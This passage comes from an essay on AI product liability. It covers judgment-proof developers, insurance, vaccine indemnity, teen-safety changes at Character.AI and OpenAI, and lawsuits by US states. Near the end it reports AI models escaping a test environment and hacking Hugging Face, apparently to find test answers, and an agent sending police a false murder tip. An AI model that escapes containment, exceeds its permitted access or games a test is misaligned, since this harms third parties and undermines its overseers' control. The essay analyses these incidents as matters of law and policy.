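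AI developers can often easily vary a product's safeguards by country, at least when the safeguards are filters and not part of the model's training. Many users in poorer countries would also have weak claims, like the user in Nairobi who has to enforce a judgment in California. The Cutter case is the closest parallel to a developer that keeps selling an older, less safe chatbot in poorer countries after launching a better one in the United States. Unlike Cutter, a developer has no unsold stock to use up, although an older model may be cheaper to run.

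AI can cause harm outside the country where it is used. If someone in Nairobi follows an AI's bad medical advice, the injury happens there, and the developer's customers in richer countries may never hear about it. But if a criminal in Kenya uses an AI agent to attack a hospital in Lyon, the injured patients are in France. They could sue in a French court, though the developer might argue that it never supplied that version of the agent in France. A developer that removed safeguards against hacking only in lenient countries would still risk claims from victims in strict ones, if they could trace the attack to its model.

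Lenient places also tend to tighten their rules after a visible accident. South Korea brought its tanker ban forward within about a month of the spill, and Arizona suspended Uber's tests eight days after Herzberg's death. Mexico's new rules for lead smelters took effect only in 2015, six years after the American limit changed, because the harm was spread across thousands of births and took researchers to detect. A fatal robotaxi crash will probably bring a quick response wherever it happens, but a chatbot that gives slightly worse medical advice in poorer countries could go unnoticed for years.

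## How firms avoid paying without changing the product

A developer can also avoid paying for the injuries its chatbot causes without changing the chatbot in any country. It may own too little to pay, pass the cost on to its customers or an insurer, or persuade a government to cover it.

### When a firm owns less than it could owe

Shavell (1986) points out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that a firm treats any liability above its assets as equal to its assets. A start-up with $4 million in assets loses $4 million whether a court orders it to pay $5 million or $500 million.

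In the earlier model, a developer that would owe 16 for an accident, and could pay it, spends ln 16 = 2.77 on care and has a 6.25% risk of an accident. If it has only 4 in assets, it chooses its spending on care, x, to minimize x + 4 × e^(-x), so it spends ln 4 = 1.39 and accepts a 25% risk. Its total cost for care and expected payments falls from 3.77 to 2.39, but the expected harm rises from 1 to 4, and victims bear three-quarters of that harm.

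The same developer would spend 1.39 on care in a lenient country where courts awarded damages of only 4. A firm this poor therefore spends the same amount under either country's law. Even if the strict country doubled its damages to 32, the firm wouldn't spend more.

Negligence works better than strict liability against firms with moderate assets, because a firm that takes the required care owes nothing. If courts require care of 2.77, a firm with assets of 8 complies, because ignoring the standard would cost it 3.08 in care and expected damages. It complies even though it could pay for only half the harm. Under strict liability, the same firm spends only 2.08 on care.

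| Firm's assets | Accident risk under strict liability | Accident risk under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 25% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 6.25% |
| 16 or more | 6.25% | 6.25% |

An AI start-up might therefore take more care under English negligence law than under a stricter European rule. But negligence law has this effect only if victims can prove that the start-up was careless, which is difficult with AI.

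One remedy is to ban firms with few assets from risky activities, but some of those firms' activities are worth having. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) imagines a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but, because accidents are unlikely, has an expected cost of only about $100,000. A firm might be willing and able to pay that amount without owning millions. For this reason, Shavell finds that the best minimum asset requirement is always lower than the harm the firm could do.

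### Putting the risk in a small company

A rich firm can make itself judgment-proof by putting a dangerous activity in a company that owns very little. In a 1966 New York case, a taxi had run over a pedestrian named Walkovszky. The taxi's owner, Carlton, had divided his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance of $10,000 per cab. The state's highest court held that this division alone did not make Carlton personally liable.

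Firms can avoid liability more easily when harm takes years to appear, because a small company can close before anyone falls ill. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) studied industries whose workers risked diseases that appear many years after exposure. They estimated that attempts to avoid liability had increased the number of small American corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980.

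That effect is surprisingly large, and small firms may have multiplied in these industries for other reasons. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* used differences between American states' laws on toxic pollution and found no clear increase in the number of small firms under strict liability, though small firms may have taken on more of the risky work. Strict liability still made pollution releases less frequent and less severe overall, so avoidance seems to have weakened deterrence without eliminating it.

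Oil companies had a similar choice after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 made a tanker's owner and operator liable, but not the owner of the oil. In June 1990, while Congress was still working on the bill, Royal Dutch/Shell said it would stop sending its own tankers to most US ports because of the liability risk. Other shipowners could still carry the oil. The Act limited this kind of avoidance by making shipowners prove they could pay for a spill up to a set amount.

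There is better evidence that protecting a parent company changes what its subsidiary does. In 1998 the US Supreme Court made it harder to hold parent companies liable for cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. Akey and Appel (2021) found that toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% at subsidiaries in parts of the country where the ruling strengthened parents' protection, compared with subsidiaries elsewhere. These plants invested less in controlling pollution and did not seem to be producing more.

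The obvious remedy is to make parent companies liable for harm their subsidiaries cause. Shavell expects this to reduce risk if the parent has assets and can control the subsidiary. The PLD partly does this for AI, because the maker of a defective model is liable even if another company sells the chatbot. A parent that put a health chatbot in a subsidiary with no money would therefore be protected if it only owned shares in the subsidiary, but not if it built the model.

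### Character.AI

Character Technologies, which runs the Character.AI companion chatbots, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Families had sued it over teenagers who harmed or killed themselves after using the chatbots. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

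Character.AI would probably have been in financial trouble even without the lawsuits, and it was on its way to being judgment-proof, or unable to pay damages, long before it filed for bankruptcy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures from the chief executive's court declaration, as reported by 404 Media. Computing cost about $10 million a month in 2025, while revenue from all sources had never exceeded $5.3 million a month. By August 2026 the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, even after cutting staff and moving to cheaper chips.

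Character.AI entered bankruptcy with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) lists two successful bids, one of over $32 million for the app, brand and models, and one of $20 million from Disney for a license to some of the technology and certain legal claims. About $24.7 million of the first bid is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). A judgment as large as the $243 million Tesla owed in the Autopilot case would be more than four times the two bids combined.

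The company asked to sell its assets free of existing claims as far as the law allows, according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the court agrees at the hearing scheduled for 7 and 8 December, people with old injury claims will generally have to seek payment from what is left in the bankrupt company, alongside its other creditors. The chatbots will keep running under a new owner, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which will be responsible for its own conduct. The new owner appears from its name to have been set up for the purchase, so it may not have much money for future claims either.

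Liability law therefore does little to control how safely the new owner runs the product. The attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia tried to address this by setting nine conditions for a buyer, but Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the standard sale contract contained none of them. However, the announced sale excludes the accounts and data of users under 18, and the judge can still add terms.

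In August 2024 Google paid Character.AI about $2.7 billion to license its technology and hired its founders. Much of the money went to shareholders, which left less for future claimants. The payment wasn't a response to the first lawsuit over a teenager's death, which a family filed two months later. The families also sued Google, and in January 2026 both companies agreed to settle several of the cases on undisclosed terms. Being able to sue a richer partner may have mattered more to these families than the legal rules on defective products.

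### Developers that can pay for most accidents

Google could easily pay damages to thousands of bromide patients. The largest AI developers can pay for a death, or a few hundred deaths, so they have the normal incentive to prevent them. They become judgment-proof only in a catastrophe. If an AI-designed disease killed two million people and courts awarded $5 million for each death, the damages would be $10 trillion.

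A developer's market value also overstates what it could pay, because much of that value comes from profits that investors expect in the future. After a catastrophe, customers might leave and governments might shut the models down, so the developer could lose those profits just when it had to pay claims.

A developer can therefore have good reason to filter out dangerous diet advice but much less reason to spend the same amount reducing a tiny chance of a global disaster. Stricter liability would not change this, whether in France alone or everywhere.

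Weil has proposed making developers pay extra damages for small accidents that reveal a risk of catastrophe. If an AI system caused modest harm while doing something that could easily have killed thousands, a jury could punish the developer for the larger risk while the developer still had the money. But it would be hard to decide which small accidents were near-disasters, and some catastrophes may happen without a smaller accident first. Shavell mentions criminal penalties as another option, since an executive may fear prison even if the company has nothing left to lose. Criminal penalties would also require proof of wrongdoing.

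### Passing the cost to deployers

A developer that can pay may still arrange for its customers to pay instead. Standard terms for business customers often cap what the developer owes them, commonly at a year's fees. The customer may also have to reimburse the developer if someone sues over the customer's use of the model. Still, several developers accept some risk by promising to defend business customers against copyright claims, perhaps because those customers would otherwise buy from a rival.

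*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, concludes that developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to deployers. It argues that deployers are often less powerful and less able to identify risks or prevent harm, and that responsibility should fall on those best placed to prevent it. The committee was mainly concerned with discrimination and privacy harms, which the PLD largely leaves out.

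When a developer and a deployer negotiate the price of a model, they may offset the law's choice of who pays for accidents. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that supplies several competing deployers. The developer first chooses how much to spend on safety training and then negotiates fees. In the main version, only the deployers pay for accidents. Tsoy says that an extension in which the developer is also liable is similar.

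A simpler example shows why. Suppose a diet app would gain €100,000 a year from using a model but expects the model to cause €20,000 of injuries, and the app and the model's developer split the net gain equally. If the app is liable, it pays the developer a €40,000 fee and pays €20,000 for the injuries, so each firm keeps €40,000. If the developer is liable instead, it charges €60,000 and pays the €20,000 itself, and each firm again keeps €40,000.

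Now suppose the developer could remove the risk with training that costs €12,000. The net gain would rise by €20,000, but the developer would get only half of that, €10,000, when it negotiated the fee, so it wouldn't do the training no matter which firm was liable. If it had three such customers, it would get €30,000 from the same training and would go ahead.

Tsoy similarly argues that a developer may underinvest in safety because it doesn't collect the full benefit of its safety work. But deployers generally invest more than would maximize the industry's profit, because a safer product helps each take customers from the others. Tsoy also finds that a minimum safety requirement increases investment, although a strict one might slow adoption or drive the developer out of the market.

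The model covers ordinary errors, not catastrophes, and assumes that fees adjust to the expected cost of accidents. But many small deployers pay a published price that they can't negotiate. If the developer became liable and kept that price, it would save the full €20,000 by doing the training. Who the law holds liable also matters if the app company has no money. A company that will never pay for injuries won't pay more for a safer AI model, whereas a solvent developer that owes the damages has to take them into account.

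Bans on exclusion clauses only partly solve the problem. They preserve the victim's claim against the developer but generally don't stop the developer from recovering the payout from a business customer. That is harmless when the customer caused the accident, for example by removing a safeguard. It is more worrying when the model was defective, since the customer could do little about it. Lawmakers could ban reimbursement only when the model was defective. Developers would probably raise their prices, but they could no longer make a particular customer reimburse them for their own mistakes after an accident.

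### What insurers do

Firms with few assets often have little reason to buy liability insurance. If a start-up has assets worth 4 and could owe 16, three-quarters of its premium for full coverage would pay for harm that its victims would otherwise bear. A government can still require the start-up to buy the insurance.

Whether this makes the product safer depends on whether the insurer can observe how careful the firm is. If it can, it can charge 16 × e^(-x), so the premium falls as the firm takes more care. The start-up then spends 2.77 on care and 1 on the premium, which it can just afford. If the insurer can't observe care, the insured firm gains nothing by being careful. The insurer will expect this and charge so much that the firm has to close.

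Some evidence comes from Texas, which in the early 2000s began requiring oil and gas producers to post bonds or similar guarantees that they would meet their environmental obligations. Boomhower (2019) found that small firms' environmental record improved substantially and that they produced less. Larger firms with better records took over most of the lost production. So the requirement worked partly by making firms more careful and partly by removing those that could stay in business only because they didn't expect to pay for their damage.

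AI insurers have far less experience than insurers of oil wells. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, has offered insurers optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. If a deployer's ordinary business policy includes such a clause, it may not cover a chatbot's mistake. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had arranged coverage of up to $300 million for AI risks, though one of its sources put the amount much lower. Either amount would be small compared with the largest claims the company might face.

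Insurance coverage also depends on where the victim sues. A standard American liability policy covers some injuries abroad, but usually only if the victim sues in the US or Canada or the insurer agrees to a settlement, so it might not cover the Paris patient's suit in France. Many British and European policies exclude claims in American courts unless the firm pays more. A large developer can buy wider coverage or pay from its own funds, but a small one may have to withhold its product from a country because no affordable policy covers it there.

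*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurance reduces harm despite making firms less worried about accidents. Insurers can inspect a firm, set its premium according to its own risk, make it pay part of each loss, or refuse to cover it without certain safeguards. But they have also underpriced risks to win business, or encouraged firms to meet requirements only on paper and hide information. Trout expects insurance to help least with small accidents involving a firm's own customers, since they may stop using an unsafe product anyway. It could help most with catastrophes that harm other people.

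Trout doesn't expect a suitable insurance market to appear by itself and proposes a narrow insurance requirement for catastrophic AI risks. A few major developers would share one specialized insurer, ideally one they owned together, which would give each developer a reason to worry about the others' safety. A developer could not meet the requirement through an insurer it alone owned, because only its own money would still be at stake.

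Trout works for a company that insures AI, although the company didn't fund the research. The main objection is that nobody knows how likely an AI catastrophe is, so any premium would be partly a guess. One possible answer is a shared pool like the one for American nuclear reactors. Reactor operators must buy private insurance and promise to contribute to the pool if one of them has a serious accident, and the insurance and pool together provide about $16 billion. An AI pool could work the same way without an accurate estimate of the risk, but even a much larger one would not cover $10 trillion.

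### When vaccine makers asked governments to pay

Vaccines provide the clearest cases of companies deciding where to sell a product because of liability. In 1976 the US government planned to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu. Insurers would not cover the vaccine, and the manufacturers refused to supply it without protection from liability. In August Congress made the federal government the defendant for injury claims, and vaccinations began that autumn.

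More than 40 million people had the vaccine before the government stopped the program in December. The vaccine had been linked to roughly one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis, for every 100,000 people vaccinated. The government paid about $90 million in claims. The insurers were right that vaccinating so many people quickly could lead to a lot of lawsuits, though they had not predicted this particular illness.

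During the COVID-19 pandemic, manufacturers made similar demands of governments around the world. The EU's contracts left the manufacturers formally liable under the 1985 directive, but member states agreed to reimburse them for much of what they might owe. Poorer countries had less bargaining power.

- **Argentina** passed a law in 2020 that protected manufacturers except in cases such as negligence. Pfizer would not accept the exception, and talks broke down. In July 2021 the government removed the word by decree, and within weeks it had a contract for 20 million doses.
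- **Brazil** objected to Pfizer's terms for months. In March 2021 it passed a law that let the government take on the liability, and it signed a contract for 100 million doses the same month.
- **India** never gave Pfizer or Moderna the protection they wanted, and neither supplied its vaccination program. Price and cold storage were obstacles too, and India had large manufacturers of its own. One of them, the Serum Institute, also asked for protection, didn't get it and supplied over a billion doses anyway.

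Argentina's case is the most persuasive because the deal followed so soon after a small change in liability law. India's case shows that a country can refuse if it has a good alternative. People without a government to speak for them were in the weakest position. Aid groups wanted to vaccinate refugees in places that no state program reached, but several manufacturers wouldn't supply doses unless someone else accepted the legal risk.

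AI developers will usually find it harder to make such demands. A government bought vaccines for a whole country, while millions of people and firms choose their own chatbots, and a country that loses access to one model can often use another. A developer's position is closer to a vaccine maker's when a health service or an army wants a model that only one company can provide.

Protection from liability is also less dangerous for vaccines than it would be for most AI. Vaccine makers had to run trials and satisfy a regulator before they could sell anything, so the threat of lawsuits was only one of several reasons to be careful. If a government protected a chatbot developer without requiring similar tests, it might remove one of the developer's strongest reasons to be careful.

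A compensation fund can at least make sure victims get paid. Lawsuits over a childhood vaccine had driven all but one American supplier out of the market by the end of 1984. Congress responded in 1986 by creating a fund for people injured by vaccines, and the fund has since paid out more than $5 billion. Patients generally have to apply to it before they can sue, but they don't have to prove the manufacturer did anything wrong. The money comes from a tax on each dose of 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents.

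That tax is the same for a safer vaccine as for a riskier one, so it gives manufacturers no reason to improve safety. An AI fund with a flat fee per user would have the same weakness. The fund could charge developers more if their models caused more injuries, but someone would first have to trace each injury to a model. For rare catastrophes there would be no injury record, so the fees would have to depend on advance safety tests, as regulation would.

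## What AI developers have done so far

Character.AI and OpenAI have both been sued in the United States over the deaths of teenagers, and both have since restricted what young people can do with their chatbots. These restrictions are the best candidates so far for safety improvements caused by liability. They helped users in other countries only where the companies applied them, and Character.AI at first checked users' ages only in the United States.

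### Character.AI's ban on chats for under-18s

On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats with its AI characters by 25 November, as Nolan reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (2025). The company cited news reports and questions from regulators. Families had been suing it for a year, and five months earlier a judge in Florida had let product liability claims go ahead.

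But government pressure had also grown that autumn. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, had demanded information from several makers of companion chatbots, and California had passed a law on such chatbots. The day before the announcement, a group of senators proposed banning them for minors. This makes it hard to say how much the lawsuits contributed.

Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for under-18s officially applied everywhere. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, gives 25 November as the date it took effect. But that day the company's new age checks covered only American accounts, according to PiunikaWeb's *Character AI age verification rollout currently restricted to US* (2025). Users in Brazil, Canada and New Zealand reported that nothing had changed for them, so a teenager there who had given a false date of birth could probably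 keep chatting. According to an undated guide on Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, users enter their own date of birth without any check.

This pattern fits the earlier model of shared and separate costs. Character.AI had to write the rule only once, but age checks add expense in every country because an outside firm has to examine selfies. They also bring complaints from adults who say the system has mistaken them for children. The company applied the rule across countries at once but began the age checks in the country with the lawsuits.

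Pressure from American courts and officials would explain why Character.AI started in the United States better than bad publicity alone, since Canadians could read the same stories about the deaths. However, companies also often try out new features at home first. Character.AI has since gone bankrupt, and its new owner will decide how strictly to enforce the ban.

### OpenAI's parental controls and age checks

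In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old boy who had killed himself sued OpenAI in California. OpenAI announced parental controls the same month and launched them in September, according to *OpenAI rolls out age prediction for ChatGPT ahead of adult content*, an article on Techstrong.ai. Parents can block ChatGPT at certain hours, switch off its memory and receive a warning if their child shows signs of acute distress. OpenAI did not limit the controls to Americans.

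The lawsuit probably sped up the controls, since OpenAI announced them so soon afterward. But the case also made headlines around the world, and the FTC opened its inquiry a few weeks later. OpenAI would have had good reason to act even if the family could not have claimed damages.

In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating which accounts belonged to minors. If the system estimates that a user may be under 18, or can't determine their age, it reduces the user's exposure to sensitive content. Adults can restore full access by sending a selfie to a verification company. The feature also had a commercial purpose. Reuters' *OpenAI introduces global age prediction feature on ChatGPT to identify minor accounts* (2026) reports that OpenAI was preparing to allow adult content, which it could hardly do without a way to tell adults from children.

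OpenAI introduced age prediction worldwide except in the EU. In *Our approach to age prediction*, the company said the EU rollout would follow within weeks "to account for regional requirements". It didn't name the requirements, but privacy law is the most likely source, since guessing someone's age from their behavior means processing personal data. If so, EU privacy law briefly delayed a safeguard that US lawsuits had probably encouraged OpenAI to introduce.

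In August 2026 OpenAI added ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stronger protections in areas such as suicide and sexual chats. Two months later the watchdog group Common Sense Media said that some of the protections didn't work as intended, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The group urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off the chatbot until it had a safe product for them. Nobody seems to have measured whether any of these changes has reduced injuries.

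### The states' lawsuits of 2026

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October, Arizona and seven states with Republican attorneys general (Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) also sued, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The eight states filed separately but used the same outside lawyers and much of the same text.

The states mainly accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe when it was harmful, especially to children. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, list examples of what the states call a false front, including an unfulfilled promise to devote more computing power to safety research and the company's claim that its app suited children of 12 or 13. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system is perfect.

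These suits rest on consumer protection law, under which a state can generally win penalties or a court order by proving that a company misled people. Unlike an injured user seeking compensation, the state generally doesn't have to prove that the product caused a particular injury, which is one of the hardest problems for the bromide patient. But a developer can reduce its exposure to these suits by promising less, which is cheaper than making the chatbot safer and doesn't protect its users.

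The suits came too late to have caused the changes described above. Fortune notes that all of the allegations may date from before ChatGPT for Teens, though the states say the current version is not clearly less dangerous. The suits are more likely to influence developers through a settlement. In August 2026, Meta agreed to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state, and then urged its competitors to adopt similar measures.

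OpenAI likewise says it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry, as Vogel's argument about carmakers would predict.

Private claims are also increasing. Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more suits in the same week as the eight states, after about a dozen earlier ones, for people who said OpenAI's products had harmed them. The California courts have combined many of these suits into one coordinated proceeding, which should make it cheaper for the plaintiffs to obtain and share evidence.

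### Which country set the standard

The United States seems to have set the standard for protecting teenagers that OpenAI applied elsewhere. The PLD was not yet in force, and OpenAI faced far more claims in American courts than in European ones. The comparison of payouts in three cities also supports this, since a developer risks the largest payout when an American jury decides a case about a death.

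Still, these safeguards can't be credited to American liability law alone, because the FTC, state officials, Congress and the news media were also pressuring the same companies over the same deaths. The safeguards were also easy to extend to other countries. OpenAI had to build parental controls only once, and they don't inconvenience adults who never switch them on. A safeguard that took more work to extend or inconvenienced more users might have stayed in the United States, as Character.AI's age checks did for a time.

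European users gained the controls but not the legal position of the families who sued. A French teenager's parents may now receive the same warning as American parents, but their right to damages still depends on French law.

### Four companion apps and an Australian regulator

Character.AI's age checks reached Australia in early 2026, after a regulator intervened. In October 2025 eSafety had sent legal notices to four companies asking how their companion chatbots protected children. The companies responded in different ways, as eSafety later described:

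- **Character.AI** introduced age checks for Australians.
- **Nomi** made or planned improvements to its age checks.
- **Chai** restricted free access to its companions, or planned to.
- **Chub AI** blocked its service in Australia.

Four companies received similar notices from Australia's regulator at the same time, and their responses included both safer products and a withdrawal. None of the responses had much to do with damages for injured children. Australia's enforceable online safety codes allow penalties of up to A$49.5 million for companies that defy a direction to comply. The similar notices and timing make this an unusually clean comparison, but four companies are far too few for a general conclusion.

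eSafety counts the withdrawal as a positive development. That is reasonable if Australian children stopped using such apps, and less so if they moved to another unsafe one. Children in other countries got no benefit from it, because Chub AI left without having to improve its product.

### Products that Europeans got late or not at all

Companies have often blamed European rules for keeping AI products out of the EU, but seldom rules about compensating injured people. In June 2023, for example, Google postponed the European launch of its chatbot Bard after Ireland's privacy regulator said it needed more information. Google launched Bard there a month later.

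In 2024 Apple withheld its new AI features from iPhones in the EU, citing the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that makes large companies open their systems to rivals. Europeans could use many of these features on a Mac months before they could on an iPhone. The law covered the iPhone's operating system but not the Mac's. A dangerous answer from the AI would create the same liability on either device, so liability can't explain the difference.

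Also in 2024, Meta refused to license the versions of its Llama 3.2 models that could interpret images to companies based in the EU, but the license let European consumers use products that other companies had built on them. This too suggests that liability was not the reason, because a developer worried about claims by injured Europeans would have restricted consumers rather than companies. Meta complained of unpredictable regulation, while it was in dispute with privacy regulators over training AI on Europeans' posts.

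Some of Tencent's licenses exclude the EU, the UK and South Korea. This fits a fear of liability better, because the exclusion applies to use in those places. But it would also help Tencent avoid privacy law or AI regulation, and we can't tell from a territorial license which of these Tencent was worried about.

### ChatGPT's health features

Health features are the AI products that developers would most plausibly withhold because of liability, since bad advice can injure people directly. On 7 January 2026 OpenAI opened a waiting list for ChatGPT Health, which lets users connect their medical records and fitness apps to the chatbot. People in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK could not join, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), which gives no reason.

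Euronews (2026) linked the exclusion to stronger local rules on health and data. heise online's *ChatGPT Health* pointed to the GDPR, which restricts the use of health data especially tightly, and to the EU's rules for medical devices, which could apply if the software had a medical purpose. The exclusion of Switzerland and the UK supports this explanation, because both have privacy laws similar to the EU's but neither is bound by the PLD.

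OpenAI also launched ChatGPT's health feature in the United States, where it could owe the most for a death. *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) announced the release on 23 July. In October the states accused the company of giving dangerous medical advice, yet in early December it was extending the feature to Android phones and desktop computers, according to OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*. The feature was still available only in the United States.

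By then the feature was also missing from Canada and Australia, although people there had been eligible for the waiting list in January. European law therefore can't be the only obstacle. The connections to medical records were built around American hospitals, and linking to other countries' health systems takes time.

OpenAI mainly withheld from Europeans the ability to connect their health data to ChatGPT, which privacy law makes difficult. Ordinary ChatGPT still answers health questions in Paris and London. OpenAI counted more than 230 million people worldwide asking such questions every week. If it had feared European liability claims over bad advice, it would have had to restrict those conversations too.

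Liability could still have played some part. If a user connected kidney test results and ChatGPT then recommended a supplement that is dangerous for people with kidney disease, the user would have a stronger legal case than if ChatGPT had answered without those results. OpenAI describes Health as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", which may help keep it outside the medical device rules, because these depend largely on the maker's stated purpose. Under the PLD, that description would not excuse a defective product.

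A launch in the UK but not the EU would be more informative, because the two have similar privacy laws. It would suggest that something else, such as liability or the medical device rules, was keeping Health out of the EU.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Developers can also harm people with a model they haven't sold. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models, including an unreleased one, could hack. It ran them in an isolated environment and switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking requests, so that it could measure their full hacking ability.

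*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, reports that the models escaped around 9 July through a previously unknown software flaw. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test. Nobody had told them to attack it. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, but OpenAI found no evidence of the escape until 18 or 19 July.

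In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) writes that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realized its own models were responsible for the breach. OpenAI later disclosed that the models had breached several other services. The reported damage was small, but the same failure could have exposed hospital records.

Product liability is poorly suited to this case. The PLD does not cover companies' losses or products that never reached the market or went into service. American product liability generally applies to businesses that sell or distribute products.

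The test for a defect doesn't fit either. It measures a product against the safety the public has a right to expect, but nobody had offered these models to the public, and OpenAI had removed their safeguards on purpose. A court would learn more by asking whether OpenAI had isolated and monitored the models properly.

That is a question for negligence law. OpenAI took days to notice the escape, which would help a claimant. Covino and colleagues also mention media reports that someone had warned the company its training methods could lead to such incidents, and those would help too. But American negligence law often doesn't compensate purely financial losses, which may be most of what a hacked company suffers. Federal computer-crime law lets victims sue, but it generally requires intentional access, and a court would have to decide whether anyone at OpenAI intended what the models did.

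Porcaro argues that courts should treat advanced AI as ultrahazardous. An old branch of strict liability covers ultrahazardous activities, which are uncommon and remain very dangerous even when people take reasonable care. Someone who uses explosives, for example, pays for the damage they cause however careful they were. Testing a model's hacking skills with its safeguards off comes closer to meeting this definition than running an ordinary chatbot does.

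The argument depends on whether reasonable care would have been enough. If a better-isolated test environment would have contained the models, the case looks like ordinary negligence. Porcaro thinks some risk to digital infrastructure remains no matter what developers do. Law professor Ryan Calo doubts that courts would impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if the courts see AI as socially useful, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*.

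Strict liability would give developers a reason to run fewer dangerous tests and to make the remaining ones safer. Running fewer would also have a drawback, since developers use these tests to find out what a model can do before releasing it.

Courts may soon have to decide how liability applies to AI agents. Kovacs reported in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (2026) that by the end of September OpenAI faced a lawsuit over its agents' attacks, and Anthropic was calling liability for autonomous AI an open legal question. Iowa's suit has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. The European Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over hacks by their agents, according to Stanciuc.

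### Why the place of testing matters

For a chatbot on sale, the applicable law usually depends on where the user and the market are, so the developer's location makes little difference. An internal test has no users or market, so European courts would normally apply the law of the country where the damage occurred. If the models had damaged a company's computers in Lyon, the company could rely on the French law of fault, which protects businesses as well as people.

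But the Rome II Regulation also requires judges to consider the safety rules of the place where the harmful conduct occurred. It would be somewhat harder to argue that a developer was careless if it ran its tests in a country with no rules on testing. Also, only the authorities in the country where a developer runs its tests can easily inspect the work or require a permit.

There may be little to enforce at present. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to report critical safety incidents, but Arnold and Llerena argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that these laws may not cover the break-in. Three of the four types of reportable incident involve actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to a billion dollars of damage. The fourth covers a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Covino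 and colleagues point out that no federal law requires reports on internal models.

A developer can't make separate versions of a test for different countries, because an escaped model can attack a computer anywhere. How strict the rules are where a test takes place therefore affects everyone's safety. Moving tests abroad would be easier than moving customers. To move its tests, Uber had to put its self-driving cars on trucks, but an AI developer could rent foreign servers and leave its engineers in California. Victims could still sue the developer where it is headquartered, so the move would help it escape regulation more than liability.

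OpenAI tightened its procedures after the break-in. It paused some internal work on its next model, Astra, until it had stronger security controls, and said the new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The lawsuit was at most one reason for these changes. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the models had also compromised parts of the company's own research systems, which any developer would want to prevent even if it never had to pay a victim.

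In a less serious case, one of Anthropic's internal agents tried to fill in US visa applications and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, according to Kahn (2026) in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*. Neither action had much effect, and Anthropic discovered both only months later. The White House then ordered the leading AI companies to disclose such incidents immediately. Lawsuits could not easily have forced companies to do this, because people don't sue over incidents they haven't heard about.

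### Lobbying over who pays

OpenAI has also tried to influence the law. In April 2026 it supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would limit developers' liability for catastrophes. The bill covered models that had cost more than $100 million in computing to train. It applied to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, at least $1 billion in property damage, and the use of AI to develop weapons such as chemical or nuclear ones. A developer would be protected if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports.

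OpenAI supported a state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm, saying the approach would reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses keep using the technology. An employee testified against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements", according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). Supporters could add that the bill would have made developers publish information in exchange for protection, and that unlimited liability might keep useful models off the market.

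The bill's weakness is that it would excuse ordinary carelessness in the cases where the harm is greatest. A developer that publishes its reports but carelessly releases a model that criminals use to cause $900 million of property damage could owe the whole amount, but it would owe nothing if the damage were $1.1 billion. The largest developers could afford to pay a few billion dollars, so the bill would remove liability that can still deter them. Ball's proposal at least makes a developer satisfy an outside body before it gets protection.

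SB 3444 doesn't seem to have become law. Even if it had, one state's law would have given OpenAI little protection in a worldwide disaster, because victims elsewhere could generally have relied on their own law.

In August, a month after the break-in, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, the state's AI safety law, which the company had lobbied against the year before. OpenAI wanted the law to require stronger cybersecurity and monitoring of models while developers are training and testing them. This would fill part of the gap that the Hugging Face case had exposed.

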